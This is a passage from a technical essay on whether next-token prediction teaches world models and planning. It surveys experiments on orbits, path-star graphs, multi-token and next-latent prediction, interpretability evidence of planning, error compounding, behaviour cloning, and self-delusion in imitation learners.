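This is a bad sign for learning from human text, which is more like championship play than random play. People mostly write down sensible actions and their usual results, so a model that learns from such records may have little information about what happens after an odd choice. GPT-4 showed a similar weakness in 2024. It solved all the researchers' seating puzzles but scored only 0.21 on a test of whether it treated two sets of clues alike when they allowed the same seating arrangements. Models have improved greatly since then, so that score is a poor guide to current ones.

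### Orbits, ellipses and forces

Planetary motion allows a harder test, because Newton's law covers many questions besides where a planet will be next. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, each written as a sequence of positions. Its predictions for new systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 on a scale where 1 means no error. The researchers then trained it further, on a limited set of examples, to output the gravitational force on a planet:

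F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A network that already used something like this law to predict orbits should have found the new task easy.

The trained model predicted forces poorly. The researchers used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions, and the program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one of them, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The same program found Newton's law when they applied it to a simple model that had the true masses, positions and velocities.

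That comparison is a little unfair, because a small planet's mass barely affects its own orbit, so the transformer couldn't have inferred it from positions. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by including two true forces from each test system in the training examples. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, and the formula was still wrong.

They suggest that such a network keeps only the distinctions it needs for its next prediction. When they trained an Othello network to output the full board, it often got squares wrong, but the wrong board had the same legal moves as the right one, so the network had recovered "enough of" the board to predict. A partial model can still be useful. When they trained a transformer to judge which player had more discs, it was right 95.6% of the time if it had first learned to predict moves, and 75.4% of the time if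 it started from scratch.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the orbit failure partly to the tokens. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a token. An untrained network has no information that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001, and Vafa and colleagues' network had learned the layout of the bins only roughly. Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates and added noise to the inputs during training so that the network would learn to correct small errors.

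What it then learned depended on how many past positions it could use. With 100 positions, a probe could recover the size and shape of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998), but the forces less well (about 0.9). This network had something like Johannes Kepler's model, which describes the curve without explaining it. With only two positions, the probe recovered the forces almost perfectly (about 0.999). Two positions are too few to fit an ellipse, but they give the planet's velocity, which together with the force on the planet determines where it goes next.

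So a transformer can represent Newtonian forces. But the networks with longer histories predicted orbits *more* accurately, because fitting a curve to many points is less sensitive to noise. Lower loss favoured the shallower model, and the researchers got the deeper one by withholding information. (Their networks output coordinates directly, so this wasn't strictly next-token prediction either.)

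The difference matters when planning a space mission. Kepler's model predicts planets well because they stay close to the same ellipses. But a spacecraft that fires its engine leaves its ellipse, so extending the old curve gives the wrong answer. Someone who can calculate forces can work out the engine's effect before firing it.

### What competence implies

The experiments so far look for a world model inside a trained predictor. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) instead proves that if an agent succeeds at a wide enough range of long tasks, anyone who can observe its choices can reconstruct how its environment works.

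The proof relies on either-or goals. Suppose that pulling a lever opens a door with some unknown probability. An agent must press a red or blue button and then pull the lever 100 times. If it pressed red, it succeeds when the door opens at most *k* times, and if it pressed blue, it succeeds when the door opens more than *k* times. A good agent presses the button that is more likely to lead to success. If the true probability is 0.8, the best choice is blue when *k* is 79 and red when *k* is 80. By varying *k* and noting where the agent's choice changes, we learn that the probability is about 0.8 without looking inside the agent. The same procedure works for every action in every state.

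The agent doesn't have to be perfect. Let δ be its maximum failure rate relative to the best possible agent, so that δ = 0.1 means it succeeds at least 90% as often. Let *n* be the largest number of steps, or sub-goals, in the tasks it can handle. Then for a transition with true probability *p*,

error in the recovered probability ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With *p* = 0.8 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.06 for tasks with 101 sub-goals and 0.006 for tasks with 10,001. Longer tasks therefore require a more accurate model, though the relative error can still be large for rare transitions.

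The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states and fixed probabilities, where every state is reachable from every other. The agent must see the full state and always make the same choice in the same circumstances. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes the last two conditions and reduces the number of goals the agent has to handle. Richens and colleagues note that their theorem shows the agent's behaviour encodes a model, but leaves open whether the agent uses it to plan.

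How much an agent's behaviour reveals about its environment depends on the range of goals it can achieve. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) considers agents that are optimal for a single reward, whose choices carry only part of the information about their environment. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows that when an agent is competent at only some goals, its behaviour can fit several worlds equally well, and guarantees are possible only for the transitions on which its success depends.

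None of this shows that low loss implies competence. The theorem assumes that the agent already succeeds at long and varied tasks, and a low loss doesn't establish that. The taxi network trained on shortest routes is a counterexample. It received a destination and chose turns, so it was an agent of a sort, and its predictions were almost flawless, but it failed as soon as something pushed it off its usual routes. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be optimal at goals one step ahead even if its choices carry no information about the transition probabilities.

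In environments that meet the theorem's assumptions, however, critics can't accept that a system can pursue a wide range of long-term goals and still deny that it has a world model. The dispute is then about how wide its competence is.

### Recovering rules that a planner can use

*From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models* (Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner, 2025) tests whether a trained predictor's model is good enough to plan with. STRIPS, a standard notation for planning problems, describes each action by the facts that must hold beforehand and the facts that the action makes true or false. To stack block A on block B, for example, a robot must be holding A, and the top of B must be clear. Afterwards, A is on B, the robot's hand is empty and the top of B is no longer clear.

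The researchers trained transformers on 100,000 action sequences for each of several puzzles, including stacking blocks, sliding tiles and delivering packages. The networks had to judge whether each action was possible at that point. This amounts to predicting which tokens can come next, but the data gave more help than ordinary text does because it included labelled examples of impossible actions. The sequences also began with actions that set up the initial facts and ended with special "test" actions, each possible only if a particular fact held.

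On the larger block-stacking problem, a standard transformer judged every action correctly in 99.4% of its training sequences, most of which had up to 50 moves. On new sequences of up to 200 moves, that fell to 23.7%, compared with 99.8% for a version whose attention mechanism favours the most recent relevant action. This mechanism suits the problem because whether a fact holds depends only on the last action that changed it.

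Núñez-Molina and colleagues then extracted explicit rules from the networks. After each action in the short training sequences, they used the test actions to determine which facts the network's predictions implied were true. If a fact held at least 95% of the time before an action, they made it a precondition, and they took the most common changes as the action's effects. They gave the resulting rules to an ordinary planning program and tested it on problems with starting points and goals that the networks hadn't seen. The planner solved every problem in four of the five domains and 98% in the fifth. It succeeded even with rules from the standard transformer that had failed on long sequences, but it solved almost nothing when the researchers extracted that transformer's rules from long sequences instead.

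The standard transformer had therefore learned enough to determine the correct rules, but it couldn't apply them reliably over 200 moves. The extraction averaged out its mistakes, and the planner applied the rules the same way every time. A fair objection is that the researchers supplied much of the answer. They assumed that each action has fixed preconditions and effects, and they specified which facts the networks would track, but nobody has a list of the facts that matter for the world at large.

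Still, the experiment helps show why a patchy model may be enough for prediction but not for planning. A predictor does well if it is right about the situations its data usually contain, and it can use different shortcuts in different situations. A planner considers actions that nobody took, so it needs rules that hold in unusual states and give the same answer however it reached a state. Next-token training doesn't guarantee such rules, which is why Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, also train a network to predict its own next internal state. Rules can also be stored outside the network, as when GPT-6 Astra writes them down for unfamiliar games. But the goal and the planner have to come from somewhere else, as in Hutter's AIXI. In the block-stacking experiment, the researchers provided both.

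## Planning problems that next-token training fails to teach

Sometimes the right next token depends on what comes much later. Someone writing a rhyming couplet, for example, has to steer the second line towards a word that rhymes. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that on some tasks teacher forcing never produces an accurate next-token predictor. They consider this a deeper problem than the one critics often raise, which is that next-token predictors can't plan because small errors pile up as they generate. If training produced an accurate predictor that occasionally slips, as the critics' argument assumes, a program that checks the output and backtracks could rescue the plan, but it couldn't do so if the predictor was never accurate.

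### The path-star task

Their test uses a graph in which several arms of equal length leave a start node. The goal is the last node of one arm, and the model has to write the path to it. Here is a small example with three arms:

- 5 → 12 → 40 → 8 → 31
- 5 → 27 → 3 → 66 → 19
- 5 → 50 → 14 → 91 → 22

The model receives the twelve edges in random order (14 → 91, 5 → 27, 40 → 8 and so on), then the start and the goal. If the start is 5 and the goal is 19, the answer is 5, 27, 3, 66, 19. This is easy to find by working backwards, because only one edge leads into 19, only one into 66, and so on.

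During training, however, the model predicts each node with the true earlier nodes in its input, and this makes most of the answer trivial.

| Node to predict | Answer so far | Easiest method |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | 5 | Trace back from 19 through 66 and 3 |
| 3 | 5, 27 | Find the edge that starts at 27 |
| 66 | 5, 27, 3 | Find the edge that starts at 3 |
| 19 | 5, 27, 3, 66 | Find the edge that starts at 66, or copy the goal |

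Bachmann and Nagarajan call the one-edge lookup a Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. A network learns the lookup quickly, and after that, training on the later nodes does not help it learn to work backwards from the goal.

That leaves the first step, which requires three backward lookups within a single prediction. A network that gets two of them right still ends up at the wrong node, so its guess is no better than before and training can't reinforce the two correct lookups. With ten candidate operations per lookup, three lookups have 1,000 possible combinations, only one of which is right. An arm with 19 nodes has 10¹⁸.

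On a new graph with three arms, a model that picks an arm at random loses log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, on the first step and almost nothing on the rest. Nearly all of its loss comes from that one token, whereas in the detective novel, naming the culprit reduced the loss too little to matter. The first step is hard to learn because a partial solution doesn't reduce the loss.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small transformer, the larger GPT-2 Large (already trained on ordinary text) and Mamba (which has a different architecture) on 200,000 graphs each. On most graph shapes, the models fitted the training examples perfectly but did no better than chance (one divided by the number of arms) on new graphs of the same shape. They found the right path 48.5–49.8% of the time with two short arms, 19.1–20.2% with five and 8.1–10.3% with ten.

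Two further checks support the explanation. Given a randomly chosen first node, the models trained on graphs with two short arms followed it to the end of its arm at least 97.6% of the time, whether or not the goal was there. GPT-2 Large, trained to output *only* the first node, still scored 50.2% with two arms, which is about chance. The first step is therefore already hard without the shortcut, and the shortcut removes the help that the other nodes could have given.

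### Changing the order or hiding the answer

The simplest remedy is to reverse the answer, so that the model writes 19, 66, 3, 27, 5. Each node is then one lookup away from the one before it. The training is still ordinary next-token prediction with teacher forcing.

A more radical remedy, teacherless training, replaces the earlier answer nodes in the input with identical dummy tokens. The model has to produce the whole path from the graph alone, so it can't use the lookup. Bachmann and Nagarajan found that the nodes nearest the goal became accurate first, which suggests that the network learned the backward method even though the answers weren't reversed.

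These are the results for GPT-2 Large, as percentages of new graphs solved:

| Graph | Ordinary training | Reversed answer | Teacherless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 arms of 4 nodes | 48.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 2 arms of 19 nodes | 49.2 | 99.9 | 0.0 |
| 5 arms of 4 nodes | 19.4 | 99.6 | 99.0 |
| 10 arms of 4 nodes | 10.3 | 99.8 | 97.8 |
| 20 arms of 4 nodes | 3.5 | 99.9 | 0.0 |

The last column has zeros because hiding the answer removes the easy tokens, and without them the model often couldn't fit even its training data. The small transformer solved only the easiest graph this way, and Mamba solved none.

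Reversal works much better, but someone has to know that backwards is the right order, and nobody knows the right order for writing a novel or a business plan. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes a milder change to the data, which inserts a node from further along the path as a subgoal before the answer. On a longer graph with two arms, a model trained this way could complete the task when it generated its own subgoals.

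### Predicting several tokens at once

Multi-token prediction keeps the true answer in the input but adds extra outputs for tokens further ahead. For a model that predicts *k* tokens from each position *t*,

loss = average over m = 1, …, k of −log P(xₜ₊ₘ | x₁, …, xₜ)

In the example graph, a model with *k* = 2 has to predict both 27 and 3 right after the start node. It can't find 3 by looking up the edge from 27, because 27 isn't in its input yet. After training, the model generates one token at a time as usual, without the extra output.

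Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* that training a model to predict one extra token was enough for it to solve small graphs with two paths. With 500,000 training examples, the model solved every new graph, while ordinary next-token training stayed at 50%. They proved, for a simplified two-layer transformer on an even smaller graph, that the extra output gives the first layer its own training signal. That layer learns to identify the goal, and the second layer learns to step backward from it.

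Huang and colleagues also tried graphs that branch at every node, so that the one-edge lookup no longer works. Ordinary training made some progress on these graphs, but multi-token prediction still did better in most settings, especially with little data or a small model, so its benefit goes beyond blocking the shortcut.

Predicting several tokens at a time helps much more on some tasks than on others. In 3-SAT, a puzzle about finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions, accuracy rose from 10.4% to 87.5% when the model predicted seven tokens at a time. In Countdown, where the aim is to combine given numbers to reach a target, accuracy rose only from 60.3% to 64.9%.

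### Predicting the next internal state

Two other methods are designed to give the network a belief state, which is an internal state that holds everything in the text so far that matters for what follows. The belief-state transformer uses one network that reads forwards and another that reads backwards, and is trained on many pairs of beginnings and endings. Next-latent prediction, which Teoh and colleagues introduced in November 2025, is meant to achieve the same result with much less computation.

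At each token, a transformer computes a final list of numbers, its hidden state, which determines the probabilities for the next token. Teoh and colleagues add a small network that takes the hidden state at one position, plus the true next token, and predicts the hidden state at the following position. The training loss becomes

loss = next-token loss + a × (error in the predicted state) + b × (error in the token probabilities it implies)

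where *a* and *b* control how much the added terms count. The small network can then make further predictions from its own output, so training can cover several steps ahead.

In the example graph, the hidden state after 27 has to yield 3. The small network can't look back at the list of edges, so it can predict that state only if the *previous* hidden state already contains the edge from 27 to 3. The transformer therefore can't wait until it reaches a node to look up the next edge. Teoh and colleagues prove that if the token and state predictions were both perfect, every hidden state would be a belief state. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this, because attention lets a transformer look up earlier details when it needs them.

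On path-star graphs with up to seven arms, next-latent prediction solved close to 100% of new cases. The belief-state transformer handled the smaller graphs but began to fail on the largest, and multi-token prediction didn't succeed on all of them either. (Teoh and colleagues ran these comparisons themselves, and note that the rival method's own developers had used an easier version of the task.)

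On a version of Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target, ordinary next-token training reached 33.1%, the belief-state transformer 42.3%, multi-token prediction up to 57.3% and next-latent prediction up to 58.7%. The gap between the last two methods was larger when they looked only one extra step ahead, with multi-token prediction at 39.2% and next-latent prediction at 54.8%. Most arithmetic errors came in the last equation, where a model that had combined the numbers badly would write a false equation that gave the target.

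The method also modestly improved results on the Manhattan taxi problem. When random detours replaced three-quarters of the turns, 95% of journeys stayed valid, compared with 85% after ordinary training. Multi-token prediction did equally well on this detour test. The score rose only from 0.65 to 0.71 on the test of whether the model allows the same continuations after two different routes to the same intersection.

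For a model with 1.3 billion parameters, next-latent prediction with one step of lookahead trained as fast as ordinary prediction, at 3.09 steps per second. With eight steps of lookahead, the speed fell to 1.73. The belief-state transformer trained at 0.89 steps per second and needed nearly twice as many parameters during training. Next-latent prediction also sped up generation by up to 3.3 times, because the small network can draft several tokens for the main model to check together.

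The gains almost disappear on ordinary language. Teoh and colleagues trained models on 100 billion tokens of educational web text and tested them on eight standard benchmarks. Average accuracy was 58.8% with ordinary training and 59.2% with the better version of next-latent prediction, which was also slightly worse at predicting the next token of web text. Larger models might benefit more, and the benchmarks were mostly multiple-choice questions that require little planning. Still, one might expect a bigger improvement if ordinary training left a large gap in planning that affected everyday language tasks.

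### What makes the task hard

*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) argues that the path-star failure is weak evidence about next-token prediction in general. Most of its experiments kept ordinary teacher forcing but changed the training examples.

One change was to choose any node on the correct arm as the goal, rather than always the last. In the example graph, one backward lookup gives the first step if the goal is 3, and two are enough if it is 66. A network can learn the one-lookup case and then extend it, and this made the original task learnable on small graphs. Training on arms of different lengths also worked. Neither change removes the one-edge shortcut, so the shortcut can't be the whole explanation, and the original task also lacks easier versions of the same problem.

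Frydenlund also doubts that the difficulty has much to do with planning. In one experiment, models first had to match each arm's first node with its last, which involves no choice between arms. They learned the task in only 4 of 80 trials. Following a chain of edges without outputting the intermediate steps seems difficult in itself.

This is a good reply to the claim that next-token training cannot teach such problems. But none of Frydenlund's methods kept working as the graphs grew, and the largest graph had only five arms. With a fixed set of training graphs, which is closer to the original experiment, the random-goal method succeeded in just 3 of 20 trials. Ordinary training may therefore be able to teach lookahead, but only unreliably.

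A later paper co-written by Nagarajan narrows the original claim further. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer to memorise one huge path-star graph, edge by edge, instead of giving it a new graph in each prompt. They also trained it on complete paths to some of the endpoints. The transformer then found paths to other endpoints, although those complete paths were not in its training data.

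Their explanation is that the network's internal representations place nodes according to their distance in the graph, including nodes that never appeared together in training. The network can then choose the first step by finding the neighbour closest to the goal, without a chain of lookups. Language models also store much of what they have learned in their weights, so they might connect facts learned in training more easily than facts given in the prompt. So far, the evidence for this comes only from artificial graphs.

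### How far models plan without writing

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, measured how long the arms can be before a model fails to find the first step. They trained each model on arms of a single length, so it couldn't build up from easier cases, and required it to answer immediately.

| Model | Longest arm with above-chance results |
|---|---|
| Small transformer, trained from scratch | 3 nodes |
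| Qwen 2.5-7B, further trained on the task | 3 nodes |
| Qwen 3-32B, further trained on the task | 5 nodes |
| GPT-4o, further trained on the task | 5 nodes |
| GPT-5.4, given examples in the prompt | 7 nodes |

This helps explain why Bachmann and Nagarajan saw complete failure. Their shortest arms had four nodes beyond the start, one more than the small transformer could handle. The table also uses a lenient standard, counting a model as successful if it has a statistically clear advantage over guessing for at least one number of arms.

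Going from a model with 1.6 million parameters to GPT-4o added only two nodes. Larger models mostly got better at handling more arms. OpenAI doesn't let outsiders train GPT-5.4, so its figure comes from prompting it with reasoning switched off. The newer GPT-6 models may do better.

Models could carry out longer plans than they could discover. Large models that Xu and colleagues trained directly on graphs with arms of six to eight nodes never beat chance, but the best models trained on shorter arms found the first step on arms of up to eight nodes. Xu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which small transformers handled at least 15 steps after training on a mix of easy and hard graphs.

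The architecture itself allows much more. In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Ma and Sojoudi (2026) prove that a transformer with *k* ≥ 3 layers can search a graph with a lookahead of 1 + 2ᵏ⁻³ steps. The small transformer that stopped at three nodes had eight layers, and a wide enough network with that many layers can look 33 steps ahead. They also prove that a two-layer transformer can learn to search unfamiliar graphs from suitable examples that show every step, including the dead ends.

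Models do much better at planning when they write out the steps. Xu and colleagues trained models to write the path backwards from the goal before answering, and after only 20 training updates the models solved graphs that needed 20 steps of lookahead. Bachmann and Nagarajan reversed the answer itself, whereas here the reversed path is the model's reasoning and the answer can follow in the normal order.

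### Evidence that language models plan ahead

Anthropic researchers reported in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku chose rhymes in advance. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts et al., 2025) describes the experiment, in which the model completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Internal features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model wrote the second line. That line normally ended with "like a starving rabbit", but when the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, it ended with "a powerful habit".

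The suppression makes this much better evidence than probes alone. *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025) cites probes that could predict two or three tokens ahead from the middle layers of GPT-J-6B, and concludes that the model was "actively planning ahead". But a phrase that makes the next word likely often makes the following two likely as well, so a probe can succeed even if the model isn't planning.

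Nainani and colleagues therefore set a stricter test. An internal feature counts as planning only if it represents a later token that isn't in the prompt. Suppressing the feature must also change the next token, change at least one token on the way to the later one, and remove the later token from the output. When the small model Gemma-2-2B wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit" for a similar couplet, no feature passed the test. The features that produced "habit" affected the output only at the last word.

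The same model did plan in some programming problems. In one, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which Python numbers as 1. When it had written the list's name, a feature for the "1" later in the sorting instruction was already active, and the model then wrote a comma to begin that instruction. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed. They could classify only 24 of 60 problems that the instruction-tuned model solved, and found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11.

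They then gave these 24 problems to the base model, which solved all 11 improvisation problems and 7 of the 13 planning problems. The comparison favours the tuned model, since the researchers had picked problems it could solve. In many planning cases the base model also planned, but sometimes towards a wrong token. In a formula that needed a 2, its features also promoted a minus sign that led to a wrong answer. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model wrote the correct formula.

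This is a small study of one small model, but it suggests that ordinary next-token training can teach some planning, and that instruction tuning makes the planning more reliable. Finishing a couplet also takes much easier planning than solving a long path-star problem, because the model needs to pick a suitable word and write towards it, but doesn't have to deduce that word through a chain of hidden steps.

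### What small graphs imply for large models

Bachmann and Nagarajan's result undermines one common argument for sufficiency in practice, that with enough data and computing power, training will find the predictor that the chain rule guarantees exists. Their models had the right kind of data and an architecture that could represent the solution, but they still didn't learn it. The result is compatible with the format claim, because writing the answer in reverse order solves the problem with the same kind of tokens. It also doesn't show that a base model with post-training must fail, because post-training can teach a model to write out its reasoning.

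A large model that reasons in writing isn't bound by the limit of seven nodes, but it still has to learn which steps to write. The model can imitate worked solutions where the text contains them, as in Malach's theorem, and rewards for correct answers can teach useful steps that the text leaves out. Learning the steps is more likely to remain difficult where the reasoning rarely appears in text and results are hard to score.

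Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that fiction is such a case. They imagine a story where a hero's friend betrays him and later turns out to be a double agent. An author would decide on the secret first and write the betrayal to fit it. A model trained on the finished text can predict the revelation from earlier clues, and so may never learn to plan the betrayal around it. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (2025) extends this argument to much simpler creative tasks, such as naming two siblings and then their parent. The natural method is to choose the parent first, but during training a model can infer the parent from the siblings in its input.

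Nobody has shown that this happens with real novels, and Bachmann and Nagarajan acknowledge that they don't know how far their result extends beyond graphs. Frydenlund's experiments give some reason to doubt that it extends to fiction, because a large collection of text contains many easier versions of the same problem, such as jokes and very short stories. It also contains plot summaries that mention the double agent in the first sentence, putting the secret before the betrayal much as reversing the path puts the goal before the first step.

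## What goes wrong when a predictor acts on its own outputs

When a model generates text, its earlier tokens, including any mistakes, become part of its input. Critics of language models mostly worry that these mistakes accumulate. A less familiar problem is that a predictor that acts can treat its own guesses as evidence about the world. This problem would remain even if the model predicted perfectly.

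### LeCun's formula

LeCun's best-known argument against autoregressive generation fits on one line. Suppose each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer somewhere from which no correct answer can follow. An answer of *n* tokens is then correct with probability

success = (1 − e)ⁿ

If each token independently has a 1% chance of making an answer wrong (*e* = 0.01), a 100-token answer has a 37% chance of being correct and a 1,000-token answer has a 0.004% chance. Training can reduce *e*, but LeCun thinks only a model that doesn't generate autoregressively can escape this decline.

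Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the argument's algebra but questions its two assumptions, that errors are independent and that the model can't recover from any of them. According to Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, LeCun called independence a strong assumption when he made the argument to the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024. Fridman asked whether a model might correct itself instead.

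If the model corrects 99% of its errors, the rate of uncorrected errors falls from 0.01 to 0.0001 per token, and the chance of success over 1,000 tokens rises from 0.004% to about 90%. This much correction allows answers a hundred times longer at the same reliability, but the chance of success still falls exponentially with length, to 37% at 10,000 tokens.

Dropping the assumption that errors are independent can change the result even more. Suppose a model makes no errors on half of its tasks and gets 2% of tokens wrong on the other half. Its average error rate is still 1%, but on tasks of 1,000 tokens it succeeds about 50% of the time without any error correction, because it completes all of the easy tasks and almost none of the hard ones.

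LeCun has also compared the problem to a known weakness of imitation learning, which is that a learner that sees only correct behaviour never learns how to fix a mistake.

### Copying an expert

A policy is a rule that maps what an agent has observed to what it does next. In behaviour cloning, a policy learns by predicting an expert's recorded actions, just as a language model learns by predicting recorded text. A cloned driving policy that steers slightly too far to the right ends up near the kerb. The expert rarely drove there, so the recordings contain few examples of how to get back, and the next mistake becomes more likely. The taxi network trained on shortest routes failed in much the same way when detours pushed it off its usual streets.

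Ross and Bagnell worked out in 2010 how expensive this drift can be. Say that a clone errs with probability ε at each step as long as it stays in situations the expert would have met, and that after its first mistake it gets every later step wrong. A mistake early in a task of *H* steps ruins nearly all of them, while a late one ruins only a few. Adding up the possibilities, for small ε,

expected number of bad steps ≈ ε × (H + (H − 1) + … + 1) ≈ εH²/2

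If ε is 0.001, a task of 100 steps has about 5 bad steps on average and a task of 200 steps has about 19, so doubling the length almost quadruples the number of bad steps. If each mistake spoiled only its own step, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) note in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that Ross and Bagnell's bound can't be improved in general, since mistakes can compound this much even in a world with only three states.

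Ross, Gordon and Bagnell then proposed a remedy called DAgger in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). The clone acts, and an expert records what they would have done in each situation it reaches. The researchers add these examples to the training data, retrain the clone, and repeat the process. The data then include situations that the clone's mistakes create. They used DAgger to teach clones to steer in the racing game Super Tux Kart, with a human as the expert, and to play Super Mario Bros., with a near-optimal planning program as the expert.

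DAgger helps only if mistakes are recoverable. Let μ be the largest loss that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. DAgger's total loss grows in proportion to μ × H, where H is the length of the drive. Near the kerb, μ is small because the expert can steer back, so the total loss grows only in proportion to H. On a mountain road, one wrong turn can ruin the whole journey, so μ can be as large as H and the total loss can again grow with the square of H.

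Foster and colleagues showed that plain cloning is often better than its reputation. They analysed cloning with the log loss used in next-token training. A low total over a sequence means that the clone gives high probability to the expert's *whole* recording, and not only to a typical step. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, they proved that

shortfall compared with the expert ≤ constant × R × log(number of candidate policies) / (number of recordings)

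where *R* is the most that a whole task can earn. H doesn't appear. If each step can earn up to one point, then R equals H and the shortfall grows linearly, as with DAgger under good conditions. Foster and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions, DAgger and similar methods can't improve on this.

A clone trained on longer recordings gets more examples from each one, and this result shows that its error rate per step, *e*, can fall fast enough to compensate for the larger *n*. People who use LeCun's formula overlook this when they hold *e* fixed as *n* grows.

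This result assumes that one of the candidate policies matches the expert. It also assumes that the clone uses the same parameters at every step, as a transformer does, so that what it learns from one step carries over to the others. If it learns a separate rule for each step, the quadratic penalty returns. Foster and colleagues tested a simulated walking robot and an Atari game and found, as predicted, that the clone's shortfall didn't grow with the length of the task. Their simplified tests of text generation gave similar but less clear results.

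Human text fits the theory less well, because different people continue the same opening in different ways. Foster and colleagues prove that when the expert's behaviour varies like this, the number of recordings needed can again grow with the square of the horizon, unless something like DAgger's recoverability condition holds. So a lot depends on whether a writer can recover from mistakes in text. A wrong line in a proof seems recoverable, since the author can cross it out, although published proofs rarely show these corrections.

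### Mistaking a guess for evidence

A model that imitates an expert perfectly can still go wrong if the expert knew something that the recordings leave out. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls the resulting mistake self-delusion and illustrates it with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog.

An expert knows which of two boxes holds a prize and always opens that box. Each box holds the prize half the time. Recordings of the expert show only which box the expert opened and what was inside. A model trained on them correctly learns that the expert opens box 1 half the time and that the opened box always contains the prize.

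Now let the model choose. It has no information about the prize, so it picks box 1 with probability ½, which is reasonable. Then it updates on the choice as if the expert had made it. By Bayes' rule,

P(prize in 1 | box 1 opened) = (½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × 0) = 1

The two products are the probability that the prize is in box 1 and the expert opens box 1, and the probability that the prize is in box 2 but the expert opens box 1. The model now assigns probability 1 to having found the prize. It would have done the same if it had opened box 2, although the true probability is ½ in both cases.

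When an informed expert opens a box, the choice is evidence about what is inside. A choice that the model makes itself, without that information, is not. The literature on causation calls this the difference between observing an action and intervening, and writes the latter with the word "do". To calculate the effect of an intervention, we leave out the factor for how likely the expert was to make that choice:

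P(prize in 1 | do(open box 1)) = ½

A predictor that acts on its own outputs can wrongly treat its actions as evidence about the world. It should learn only from what it observes after acting. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI avoids this error because its predictor receives actions as inputs and never has to predict them.

Experience can strengthen the delusion instead of correcting it. Ortega and colleagues simulated a row of five levers. The best lever pays out with probability 0.75, and the others with probability 0.25. The expert pulls the best lever 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. A model trained to imitate this expert starts with a 20% belief that lever 3 is the best. Suppose it pulls lever 3 and gets nothing. Its belief should fall to 8%, and it does if the model treats the pull as its own intervention, but it rises to 33% if the model treats the pull as the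 expert's.

A model that keeps pulling lever 3 can grow more confident that it is the best lever without receiving a payout, because an expert is six times as likely to pull the best lever as any particular other lever, while an empty result is only three times as likely from a bad lever as from the best one. In one simulation, the model pulled lever 3 in 19 of 20 rounds, although lever 1 was the best, and earned only five payouts. In another, it got stuck mostly on lever 2, and in a third it happened to settle on lever 1. When the researchers treated the model's pulls as interventions, it tried several levers in all three runs and ended up mostly on lever 1.

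The proposed fix changes what the model sees in training. At each step, the model predicts what an expert who knows the hidden fact would do, then takes its own action, which goes into the history. The expert then reveals what they would have done, and the loss depends on how much probability the model gave to the expert's action. The model thus learns what an informed expert would do after a history of uninformed choices. Ordinary prediction works for the results of the model's actions. Ortega and colleagues call the training signal for actions counterfactual teaching and the one for results factual teaching.

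This method resembles DAgger, since both need an expert to comment on the learner's own behaviour. But DAgger becomes less useful as the clone becomes more accurate, whereas self-delusion persists however capable the model is and however much text it was trained on. Recordings alone can't correct it either. If the expert opened box 2 and the model chooses box 1, the rest of the recording no longer applies, and a different recording that starts with box 1 may come from a day when the prize was somewhere else. Ortega and colleagues left this as an open problem.

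This problem weakens the claim of sufficiency in the limit more than the other three claims about sufficiency. A perfect predictor of expert behaviour can still choose actions badly, and more data of the same kind won't help. But the delusion arises only when the expert acts on a fact hidden from the predictor. If the recordings show which box holds the prize, the predictor reaches the same conclusion about the prize whether it observes a choice or makes that choice itself. Text also often reveals whether its writer is guessing, and a very good predictor of all kinds of text might use such signs to avoid treating a guess as knowledge.

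Ortega and colleagues open with an imagined fast-food assistant that says the menu is cheeseburgers, accepts a customer's correction that it is tacos, and then says cheeseburgers again. Current chatbots rarely make such an obvious error, but a model that invents a court case in its first paragraph and reasons confidently from it in the fifth is arguably making the same mistake. It is treating its own output as evidence that the case exists, because in most of its training text, someone who named a case had looked it up.

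### How long a task models can finish

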